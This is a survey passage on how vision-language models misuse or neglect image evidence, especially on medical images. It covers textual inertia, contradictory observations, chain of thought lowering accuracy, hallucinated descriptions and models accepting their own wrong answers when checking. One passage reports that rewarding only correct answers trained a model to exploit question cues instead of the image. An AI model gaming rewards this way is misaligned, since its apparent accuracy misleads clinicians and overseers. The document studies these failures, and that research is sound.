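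In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off attention to the image partway through an answer to see whether accuracy fell, a more direct approach than measuring attention. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count the objects of a certain colour in one quarter of an artificial scene. Cutting access to the image before the model had written down the colours reduced accuracy more than cutting it afterwards. Giving the model a written list of the objects with their colours made it robust to the cut, but the same list without the colours did not.

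The researchers also replaced the model's internal states for the image with those from a different scene. Doing this before the model had written the colours moved its answers towards the count for the other scene, while doing it afterwards had a smaller effect. The experiment resembles a smaller version of VisualSwap. It suggests that swapping the image so often fails to change the answer because the model depends less on the picture once it has written the fact it needs, which works well when that fact is right.

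### The dispute over model size

Shi and colleagues conclude that larger models do no better, and often do worse. Among the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy fell after the swap by 39.4 points with 8 billion parameters, 48.3 with 32 billion and 54.6 with 235 billion. But the larger models fell further partly because they started from a higher baseline. Their accuracy after the swap was 36.6%, 36.6% and 34.1%, which is better described as no improvement than as a decline. Among the instruct versions, accuracy after the swap rose from 46.6% with 8 billion parameters to 61.8% with 32 billion, then levelled off at 61.3%.

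Fan and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by keeping only the pairs that a model can solve. In the same kind of test, with the old reasoning and the cue in one response, the share of correct new answers rose from 49.5% for the 8B Qwen3-VL instruct model to 59.0% for the 32B version, and from 15.8% to 31.8% for the thinking models of the same sizes. With a new user turn instead, the share rose with model size in all five model series they compared. *Seeing Is Not Checking* also found that recovery improved with size, though slowly and with a plateau.

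Each model size has its own set of solvable pairs, so the larger models may have faced harder questions. The short replies may also have held back the smaller thinking model more than the larger one. On balance, greater size seems to reduce the problem somewhat without solving it. The evidence that size makes the problem worse comes from the thinking versions of one model family and from a measure that penalises a high baseline.

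### When a later look contradicts an earlier one

In *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied what second looks produce when nobody has tampered with the image or the reasoning. They examined traces from four thinking models on questions about counting, spatial relations and fine visual detail. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted each statement about what the image shows and marked pairs that contradicted each other. Human annotators agreed with its judgments on 98.7% of the 800 traces they checked.

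Most later looks repeated earlier ones. In 91% of the samples, at least one look restated an earlier observation, while only 20% contained a look that added information. In 42% of the samples, the model made two contradictory observations without resolving the contradiction. In one sample, it wrote that the sign for the beach pointed left, which was correct, and later that all the signs pointed right. Models explicitly marked an earlier observation as wrong in only 9% of the samples.

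Later looks were also no more accurate than earlier ones. To avoid comparing easy questions with hard ones, Ma and colleagues grouped the traces by their number of looks. In each of the four largest groups, accuracy on the detail in question stayed within one point from the first look to the last. Between consecutive looks, the observation changed from right to wrong in 4.2% of cases and from wrong to right in 4.0%.

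When a correct observation came first and a wrong one later, the final answer matched the wrong one in 68.9% of cases and the correct one in 24.6%. When the correct one came later, the answer matched it in 81.4% of cases. This could mean later text has more influence on the answer, or that the later observation reflects an answer the model had already begun to favour.

To separate these explanations, the researchers took one correct and one wrong observation from a trace, added both to the end of that trace in either order, and had the model answer. In some runs, they replaced the second observation with a correct but unrelated one of similar length. The model had written all of these observations itself.

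| Last two observations before the answer | Accuracy | Accuracy with a hint about the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong | 20.9% | 66.6% |
| Wrong, then correct | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Correct, then unrelated | 89.4% | not tested |
| Wrong, then unrelated | 13.9% | not tested |

The same two sentences gave opposite results depending on their order. In the rows with an unrelated observation, the earlier sentence still had an effect, so it wasn't too far back to matter. It lost its influence only when a contradictory sentence followed it.

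People did the reverse in the 1967 experiment with coloured chips, favouring the urn that the first 30 chips suggested. But the experiment with models probably exaggerates how strongly they favour later text, because a sentence placed directly before the answer looks like the model's final conclusion. A person finishing someone else's notes might also treat such a sentence as a correction. In the original traces, where the model placed the observations itself, the answer followed a wrong later observation less often.

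### Why the first hypothesis doesn't always win

These results seem to conflict with VisualSwap, where the old reasoning came first and usually determined the answer. They also seem to conflict with the video experiments in the previous section, where a false statement in the first step did more damage than one in the third.

The results fit together if an early statement influences the answer mainly through the reasoning that the model builds on it. In the video experiments, a false first step affected all the steps after it. Ma and colleagues added both observations after the reasoning was complete, so the model built no further reasoning on either, and its answer followed the later one. In VisualSwap, the model often writes no new observation that contradicts its old reasoning. The old text is then both the earliest and the latest description of the image, and only the image itself contradicts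 it.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this account. They took cases in which a model had given the correct new answer despite the old reasoning, then deleted the new evidence it had written and let it continue. The old answer came back in 69.0% of cases, compared with 9.8% when the new evidence stayed. Without any old reasoning in the input, the same deletion raised the rate only from 1.3% to 7.2%. The model had access to the correct image throughout, so its correct answers had depended heavily on the written observations.

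Written text tends to influence the model's answer more than the image does, and later text tends to influence it more than earlier text. An initial hypothesis survives when it determines which observations the model writes next, but a contrary observation near the end can overturn it. In the pneumonia example, the model wrote about consolidations and never mentioned the raised hemidiaphragm. A line about the hemidiaphragm just before the diagnosis might have changed it, but a false line in the same place might just as easily have overturned a correct diagnosis.

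### Telling the model that its observations conflict

The last column of the table above shows the effect of a hint. After the two observations, the researchers added a sentence in the model's voice saying that its observations of a particular detail disagreed and that it would check again. The hint named the object and the attribute, such as the direction of the sign, but did not indicate which observation was right.

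With the hint, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 66.6% when the wrong observation came last, and fell by only one point when the correct observation came last. If the hint had only made the model switch, accuracy would have fallen sharply in the second case, so the model must have used either the image or the rest of its reasoning to choose between the two observations. The order still mattered, since accuracy remained 15 points higher when the correct observation came last.

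PINC, which stands for Pause, Inspect, Notify and Continue, turns this into a method:

1. The system holds back the model's answer when the reasoning is complete.
2. A small language model reads the reasoning and looks for sentences that contradict each other. If it finds any, a second one identifies the object and attribute in dispute.
3. The system adds the hint to the end of the reasoning.
4. The model continues and gives a new answer. If there was no contradiction, the system returns the original answer.

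Neither detector receives an image. Ma and colleagues trained them on made-up reasoning about 1,000 imaginary scenes generated by Claude Opus 5.5, with contradictions planted in known places. They shuffled the sentences so that the detectors couldn't rely on where a contradiction usually appears. On a test set of real and made-up traces, the pair gave the right output 94.0% of the time.

PINC raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points on samples whose original traces contained contradictions, and by 4.1 points over all samples. It added 9–13% to the number of tokens the models generated. Sampling three answers and taking the majority required much more computation and raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 points.

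A general reminder to look for conflicts, added to every trace, raised overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. It helped on samples with contradictions but lowered accuracy on the others by 0.8–3.0 points. Much of the full hint's benefit came from stating that a conflict existed. In tests on two models and two benchmarks, a hint that only named the detail and suggested looking again raised accuracy by 1.2–1.8 points. Stating only that a conflict existed raised it by 6.3–8.3 points, and the full hint raised it by 9.7–13.2 points.

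PINC works only if the model has written the contrary evidence somewhere. Its detectors therefore miss traces that are consistently wrong, including the clearest cases of confirmation bias, such as the pneumonia trace. A later section examines whether a model can catch such errors by judging its own answer.

### Changing a correct answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing answers more readily can also do harm, because a model may abandon a correct one. The study split each reasoning trace at its line breaks and made the model answer first with no reasoning, then after each added piece. It counted a case as "harmful overthinking" if some partial trace gave the right answer but the complete one did not, and as "verbose" if the model kept the right answer and merely went on writing.

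In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall. When it looked again, it wrongly wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its total to five. Its arithmetic was consistent with the new observation, so the error came from the second look.

Harmful overthinking, where a model reaches a correct answer but ends on a wrong one, affected between 3.9% and 23.3% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Stopping at the first correct answer would raise accuracy by the same number of percentage points, but no real system could do this without already having the answer. The rates also include lucky guesses that the model later replaced with wrong answers. A model guessing independently among four options at ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real answers at successive points aren't independent, so lucky guesses inflate the rates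 less than this figure suggests, and harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. Still, the rates are best read as upper limits on how often a model abandons an answer it had good reason to give.

Another model classified the cause of each change from a right answer to a wrong one. Visual errors and faulty logic were the main causes, and calculation errors were never the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. For ThinkLite-VL, 74% of these changes on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems, came from misreading or inventing something in the image. This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that later looks at the image introduce about as many mistakes as they correct.

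Stopping the reasoning early is not a good solution. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending it once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some models abandon a correct answer and later return to it, so stopping early can leave them with a wrong one.

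## Step-by-step reasoning on medical images

A doctor might want a model to explain its reasoning before giving a diagnosis, but asking for an explanation can lower accuracy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared chain of thought with direct answering for seven models on five medical VQA datasets. One prompt asked for a single word or phrase, and the other asked the model to reason step by step. Every model's average accuracy was lower with reasoning:

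| Average over five datasets | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13% | 67.04% | −5.09 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.41% | 57.02% | −1.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47% | 46.22% | −4.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43% | 59.10% | −3.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17% | 58.19% | −4.98 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.41% | 61.87% | −8.54 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.42% | 62.09% | −14.33 |

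Accuracy fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, though by very different amounts. More than half of Gemini's loss came from PMC-VQA, where its accuracy dropped from 55% to 41%. On the other four datasets, it lost less than 3 points on average. The two medical models lost the most, possibly in part because they were trained to give short answers and the step-by-step format differed from their training.

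Wu and colleagues also found that chain of thought helped Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks, and they suggest that medical images are a special case. But *Look Light, Think Heavy* also reports losses outside medicine, of 4.6 points on locating objects, 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge, and 4.8 on counting. The effect of chain of thought probably depends on whether a question relies mainly on perception, as many medical questions do.

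### From image to description to answer

Wu and colleagues divide chain of thought into three stages. The first, embedding, combines the image encoder's tokens $Z_{vis}$ with the embedded question $\mathcal E(X_{text})$ to form the input $H=[Z_{vis};\mathcal E(X_{text})]$. The model then describes what the image shows, with probability $P(C_{perc}\mid H)$. Finally, it reasons towards an answer from the input and that description, with probability $P(C_{reason}\mid H,C_{perc})$.

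The description stage reduces the image to a few words. If the model describes a faint haze as "consolidation", the third stage builds on that word, and the error can affect the rest of the reasoning. The third stage still has the image as input, but Wu and colleagues argue that models rely on the description instead, citing earlier work on attention moving from image to text.

They also blurred the images in one dataset. Accuracy dropped sharply with chain of thought and more gradually with direct answering. Removing the image or blacking it out had a similar effect. They conclude that chain of thought depends more on the image, while direct answering can rely on guesses from the question. That may be right, but chain of thought about a black image may also end with a statement that the question can't be answered, which would count as an error.

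In this account, a misread image leads to the wrong diagnosis, whereas in the pneumonia example from *Dialectic-Med*, the diagnosis came first and the false finding followed. If direct answering reveals a model's initial hypothesis, confirmation bias also can't explain the overall loss of accuracy, because a model that always kept its first answer would score the same with and without reasoning. A lower score with reasoning means that reasoning changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Textual inertia after an early misdescription better explains that loss, though confirmation bias may still account for errors that occur both with and without reasoning.

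### Supplying what the model failed to see

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the description stage by giving models either the coordinates of a box around the relevant region or a description of the image written by an expert-level model. They tested the boxes on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions and the only one of their datasets with marked regions.

| Accuracy on SLAKE | Direct, no help | Chain of thought, no help | Direct, region and description | Chain of thought, region and description |
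|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

The box alone raised chain-of-thought accuracy by 7–9 points for InternVL3, Lingshu and Hulu-Med, and their direct accuracy by at most 4. The description alone raised Qwen3-VL's chain-of-thought accuracy by 15 points. With both, reasoning no longer lowered accuracy for three models, but it beat direct answering by at most 0.2 points.

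A deployed model may have neither a box marking the right region nor a correct description of it. Someone has to read the scan to provide these, which is often what the user wants the model to do. Wu and colleagues suggest using existing reports and clinical notes, but these can be wrong, and incorrect boxes and descriptions severely lowered accuracy in their tests.

The gains fit two explanations. The description may supply what a model with weak perception missed, or it may counter confirmation bias by giving the model a correct description before it settles on a guess.

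Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, also compared expert descriptions with the models' own. Their test has 720 radiology teaching cases, each with several images and five possible diagnoses. Expert findings raised the models' accuracy, while the models' own findings raised it slightly or lowered it. Longer reasoning helped only when a model already read the images reliably, and could otherwise amplify its misreadings.

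This points to weak perception, as does their analysis of 202 reasoning steps. Of the 44 steps with errors, 34 involved misunderstanding an image and 10 involved faulty reasoning. But these categories don't show what caused a false description. "Patchy consolidations" would count as an image error even if the model wrote it because it had already settled on pneumonia.

### A test that would separate the two

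A test could use cases that a model gets wrong after reasoning and in which experts have identified the decisive feature. Researchers would ask the model about that feature alone in a new session, several times, using both the original image and a similar one without the feature. If the model can't tell the images apart, perception is the problem.

If the model can describe the feature, the researchers would restart its reasoning with the correct diagnosis, the wrong one or a neutral sentence of similar length, and have it describe the feature again. If the model has confirmation bias, the wrong diagnosis should make its description less accurate, even though the image is the same. Wu and colleagues neither checked whether the model could describe the feature nor restarted its reasoning, so their results don't show whether it has confirmation bias.

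*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) uses similar controls for spatial questions about non-medical images. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, in a separate turn, kept eight models within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly. Their own reasoning significantly lowered accuracy for six of the eight, by up to 9.2 points, and showing the image again afterwards recovered at most 0.8 points. The loss therefore came from the content of the reasoning. It was less general when one artificial depth test was excluded, with three models losing accuracy and one gaining.

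*MedProb* (2026) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read answers from a model's intermediate layers. In one case, the model correctly described a lobulated shape and a cartilage-like colour, but then built a false account of disease around them and wrongly answered "yes". The probe's answer was correct. This suggests that the model had extracted useful evidence and then reasoned badly from it. But the probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may use patterns in the dataset that the model doesn't use.

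### Anatomy that defies expectations

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. The questions were basic, such as how many kidneys a scan shows or which side the heart points to. Mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. The table also gives the "bias rate", the share of answers about unusual images that would be correct for typical anatomy.

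| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students (mean) | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

Models still answered "two" 96% of the time when a patient's kidneys had fused into one. The students' scores show that people with little radiology experience can read most of these images.

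Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models were barely more accurate on unusual anatomy, scoring 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. More reasoning effort also made little difference for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied by only 1–4 points across settings.

Warning models that an image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4–14 points for most models tested, but lowered GLM-4.5V's by 6 points. Such a warning may change what a model expects without making it examine the image more closely. When Mayer and colleagues gave models a false expectation of unusual anatomy, the models failed on the typical images instead. When asked whether anything in an image was atypical, models answered yes for most of the typical images as well as most of the atypical ones.

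These errors clearly follow the prior, but they may not be confirmation bias as defined earlier. The question "How many kidneys are there?" is directly about the decisive feature, and the models still got it wrong. Mayer and colleagues think both weak visual representations and strong expectations contribute to the errors. They found that image encoders separated typical from unusual anatomy poorly, although averaging over each image could have hidden small details.

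### Scoring the reasoning path

*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning with reference steps for 1,079 medical questions, because final accuracy doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. The steps follow the order in which many clinicians described their work: identify the type of examination, note the key features, reach a conclusion and add any further analysis.

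Precision is the share of the model's steps that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference steps that the model covers. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

*M3CoTBench* compares a model's reasoning steps with a reference. If the model writes four steps and three match a five-step reference, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. The benchmark also measures correct steps per unit of time, how much reasoning slows the model down, and whether the model follows a similar order of steps on similar tasks. Its "impact" score is accuracy with step-by-step reasoning minus accuracy with direct answering.

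Prompting for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer lowered the scores of 15 of the 18 models. Lingshu-7B lost 7.9 points, close to its loss in the study by Wu and colleagues. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed by less than half a point, while the two Qwen3-VL thinking models gained 3.5 and 4.5 points. A prompt for a direct answer doesn't necessarily stop a thinking model from reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

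Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, 66%, but it had helped to draft the reference steps and was one of the models that graded the answers. Experts revised the steps, which reduces any bias in Gemini's favor but may not remove it. GPT-5 had a precision of 64% but a recall of only 48%, because it often skipped the steps and went straight to the answer.

In one error the researchers examined, a model treated secondary signs in an eye image as the main evidence, diagnosed the wrong kind of glaucoma and recommended the wrong treatment. They report that later steps often justified an early mistake instead of correcting it, but give no count. The scores alone can't identify this pattern. In the pneumonia example, precision would penalise the false finding, but it wouldn't show whether the finding led to the diagnosis or the other way round.

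### Descriptions that do not depend on the image

A model can describe an image in convincing detail even when the image has no effect on its answer. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this by asking the same question about the correct image, a blank one and a randomly chosen one. Their "hallucinated visual reasoning rate" is

$$\text{HVRR}=P(\text{visual claim and } a_{\text{real}}=a_{\text{swapped}}),$$

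where a visual claim is a statement about the image that adds something not in the question, and the $a$ terms are the answers with the real and the swapped image. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions. The models made visual claims in 68–74% of responses, and HVRR was 38–43%.

Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that 38–43% of visual claims are hallucinated, but that figure is a share of all responses. Among responses with a visual claim, the answer stayed the same 53–61% of the time.

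Even so, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because a question like "Is the liver normal?" can have the same correct answer for two different scans. HVRR was lowest, at 24–31%, on PMC-VQA, where multiple-choice options make such coincidences less likely. Some examples are clear failures, though. One version, shown a chest X-ray and asked about the liver, noted that this was the wrong kind of image but still described the liver as normal.

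The version trained with rewards for correct answers about medical images was the most accurate, at 58.8% against 56.5% for the original model. It was also the least sensitive to the image, changing its answer 39.8% of the time when the image was swapped, compared with 48.2%. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore train a model to exploit clues in the question.

A later paper, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), adds tests with no image, with scrambled images and with look-alike images. Substituting a look-alike lowered models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48–61 points on general ones. This difference may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose look-alikes whose recorded answer differed from the original image's, and the two answers may be to different questions.

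The researchers also trained a model, CORAL, with an extra reward for changing its answer when a similar-looking image replaced the original. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points. But CORAL kept the same answer 70% of the time when the image was scrambled, up from 52% for the original model, so the training did not clearly make it rely more on the image.

Models can also describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from late 2025 about images without attaching any, and the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. A small text-only model trained on one chest X-ray benchmark outscored radiologists. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

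### Frontier models in late 2026

Newer models handle missing images better but still make many errors about what is in an image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. None reported a finding on a blank image, but the models could request a better image, which may explain some of the contrast with *Mirage*.

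The main test used software to replace a lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Their "evidence sensitivity gap" is

$$\text{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit}),$$

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that merely detects editing. Gemini 4 Argon denied the lesion on 58.9% of erased images and about 12% of controls, for the best ESG of the nine, 0.47. The nine models still reported the finding on 41–62% of the erased images.

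Some of those reports may have been correct, because the software sometimes left part of a lesion behind. Specialists judged only 20 of 36 sampled edited images to be free of the finding. The models still reported the finding 43% of the time on those 20 images (95% confidence interval 32–56%).

Pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy avoid this problem. Gemini 4 Argon said there was no polyp in 79% of frames without one, but also in 32% of frames with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 68% and 36%. Errors in both directions suggest that the models have trouble seeing polyps, in addition to any tendency to report what the question mentions.

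A small test by a dermatologist also points to weak perception. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave two models photographs of 200 biopsied skin lesions, with six possible diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 42% right. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had fine-tuned for this task on skin images, got 62%. The photographs therefore contained useful information that the newer models missed or misinterpreted, although the fine-tuning gave the older network an advantage.

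More reasoning did not solve the problem in the erasure test. Gurram and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 150 cases, using several settings that included a cautionary prompt and the highest reasoning effort. The models still reported 37–66% of the erased lesions. They were not tested with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether written reasoning still makes the newest models less accurate on medical images.

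## Why models accept their own wrong answers when asked to check them

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An equation may take many steps to solve, but substituting a proposed solution back in shows whether it is correct. Few questions about images can be checked this way. To check a diagnosis of pneumonia, a model has to look again at the same X-ray it may have just misread.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models check their own answers in medical VQA. Its audit, VeriMap, covers five datasets and six small open-weight models, three of them medical.

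### How VeriMap scores a check

A model first answers a question about an image. The researchers then give the same model that answer in a new session, along with the image and the question but no other text from the first session. The prompt does not indicate who wrote the answer. The model judges the answer correct or incorrect, states its confidence and briefly explains its judgment. A separate language model compares each answer with the reference answer. An expert reviewed 100 of these comparisons and agreed with 98.

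A false acceptance occurs when the model judges a wrong answer to be correct, and a false rejection when it judges a correct answer to be wrong. Their rates are

$$\text{FA}=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}},\qquad \text{FR}=\frac{\text{correct answers rejected}}{\text{all correct answers}}.$$

Balanced accuracy gives the two equal weight:

$$\text{BAcc}=1-\frac{\text{FA}+\text{FR}}{2}.$$

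Balanced accuracy is a better measure than ordinary accuracy because a model that accepts every answer scores 50%, as does one that rejects every answer. Under ordinary accuracy, a model that accepts everything would score high whenever most of the answers are right.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their correct ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 55%. An acceptance is therefore only $0.81/0.71\approx1.15$ times as probable for a correct answer as for a wrong one (the likelihood ratio from the first section). If a model answers 41% of questions correctly, roughly the average in these experiments, its acceptance of an answer should raise our confidence in that answer only from 41% to about 44%.

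Phi-4-Multimodal accepted 46% of its wrong answers, and HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92%. In a smaller comparison of five models, each accepted its wrong answers more often on medical images than on general ones, by 22–34 percentage points.

The prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so these models could not reason in writing first. Thinking models might do better, but that is far from certain because written reasoning often lowers accuracy on medical images.

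### Accepting one's own errors more than other models'

A model might accept its own errors because it accepts most answers. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, which produced 122,364 judgments. They compared how readily each model accepted its own errors and those of the others, adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

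They report the comparison as an odds ratio, the odds that a model accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model accepts its own errors as readily as other models' errors. The six ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma. Suppose a model would accept a certain wrong answer 60% of the time if another model had written it, which is odds of 1.5. If the model had written the answer itself, a ratio of 2.32 would raise the odds to 3.48, or a probability of 78%, and a ratio of 8.53 would raise them to 12.8, or 93%.

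A model could accept its own errors more often without recognising or favouring its own work. If it checked by silently answering the question again and comparing the two answers, it would accept its own answers more often, both wrong and correct, because it tends to reach the same answer twice.

In a second experiment, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, models accepted their own correct answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones. The 7.1-point difference between these two gaps (95% confidence interval 2.2–12.0) came mostly from Gemma-4, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its own correct answers about as much as its own wrong ones.

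Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain why models accept their own errors. Silent re-answering, where a model answers the question again and compares each proposed answer with its own, probably could. Models that answer correctly all give the same answer, but those that answer wrongly often give different ones. A model that re-answers would therefore favour its own answers over other models' more strongly when its own are wrong.

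### Using the image more, or starting again

If the models accept wrong answers because they neglect the image, making them rely on it more should help. Jin and colleagues first tested how much the verdicts depended on the image by replacing each image with a very similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Changing the image therefore affected the verdicts, but the models stopped accepting wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones. A similar scan may show the same finding, in which case the model should still accept a correct answer.

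Pointing the models to the relevant part of the image didn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones either. In 194 cases where the dataset marks the relevant region, drawing a box around it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4. Cropping the image to that region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of correct answers by 23.8.

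Another possibility is that seeing the proposed answer anchors the model. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model answer the question again. For 79.0% of the wrong answers, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. In a closer analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. A check based on agreement between the two answers accepted about 90% of the wrong ones, which is worse than asking the model directly.

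Some of this repetition is unavoidable because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong attempts always match. In at least one version of the test, the researchers also reused the original prompt and had the model pick its most probable token at every step, which makes a different answer unlikely.

These results differ from those of Shi and colleagues and Fan and colleagues, whose models often recovered after a new user turn or once the old reasoning was removed. Those models could reason before answering, while the prompt here asked for a concise answer. The errors may also have differed in kind. If a medical model repeats a mistake with none of its earlier text in the input, textual inertia isn't the cause.

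### Repeating and rewording the check

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, varied the wording of the check. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered a question, judged its answer and tried again if it rejected that answer. Across five prompts for the judging step, final accuracy on everyday images ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%, and a different prompt was best for questions about tables. Having the model write its own check questions first worked less well. On tables, accuracy was 53.7% with one such question and 51.4% with three. A larger model from another family was generally a better judge than a smaller one, but using it means running a second model.

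Zhu and colleagues propose averaging several differently worded checks. Suppose each of $K$ checks gives an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimates are right on average, their errors have variance at most $\sigma^2$, and the covariance between any two errors is at most $\rho\sigma^2$, then the expected squared error of the average is at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

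If five checks have unrelated errors ($\rho=0$), the variance of their average is $0.2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single check. If the errors are closely related ($\rho=0.8$), it is $0.84\sigma^2$, so the extra checks add little. VeriMap suggests that the errors in checks by one model are closer to being closely related than unrelated. It also found that the checks lean towards acceptance, so they probably share an error that averaging can't remove.

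Instructions to check can also backfire, as the cue in *Seeing Is Not Checking* did for some models on charts and mathematics.

A check is more useful when it brings in information that the first answer lacked. *MUSE* (2026) gives an example from a jigsaw task, in which a model chooses the patch that completes a picture. Models often chose patches with plausible content whose edges didn't line up with the rest of the picture. A program measured the difference in pixel values along the seam, and the model tried again if the difference was large. Accuracy rose for every model tested. Checking is easier than solving in this task because a program can measure the seam without understanding the picture, but no such calculation exists for checking a diagnosis of pneumonia.

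### Turning an answer into a visual test

Jin and colleagues looked for a medical equivalent. In a preliminary probe, they took accepted answers that disagreed with a fresh answer from the same model. They used each pair only to identify the smallest visible difference between the two answers. They then had the model look for that feature without seeing either answer, and used what it observed to choose between them. Across all accepted answers, the probe caught 23.9% of the wrong ones but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

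They developed this into MirageCheck, a method that reviews only the answers the model has already accepted. To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around one lung and the model is asked which side it is on. The fluid is on the patient's right, which appears on the left of a standard film. The model answers "left" because the fluid is on the left of the image, and it accepts that answer when it checks.

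1. **Contrast.** In a new session, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says "right". Without the image, it then turns the disagreement into a neutral question: on which side of the image is the fluid, and on which side is the letter R that marks the patient's right?
2. **Measure.** In another session, the model receives the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It reports that the fluid and the letter R are both on the left of the image. This observation is now fixed.
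3. **Bind.** The model receives the observation and the two answers in random order, with no image and no sign of which answer came first. It picks "right". The original answer was "left", so the system revokes the acceptance.

The rival answer is used only to decide what to look for and doesn't itself count as evidence. If the observation had supported "left", the acceptance of that answer would have stood.

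The method works less well when the rival answer is poorly chosen. In the pneumonia example, a rival answer of atelectasis could lead to a question about the height of the diaphragm. A rival answer of heart failure probably wouldn't, and the observation might then favour pneumonia again.

The table compares MirageCheck with a plain check and three other methods. In self-grounded verification, the model describes the image before it receives the proposed answer. CausalLens and ClearSight increase the image's influence inside the model. The figures average the paper's results across the six models, and the false rejection rates are calculated from the other two columns.

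| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| ClearSight | 69.9% | 21.5% | 54.3% |
| CausalLens | 64.4% | 26.5% | 54.6% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

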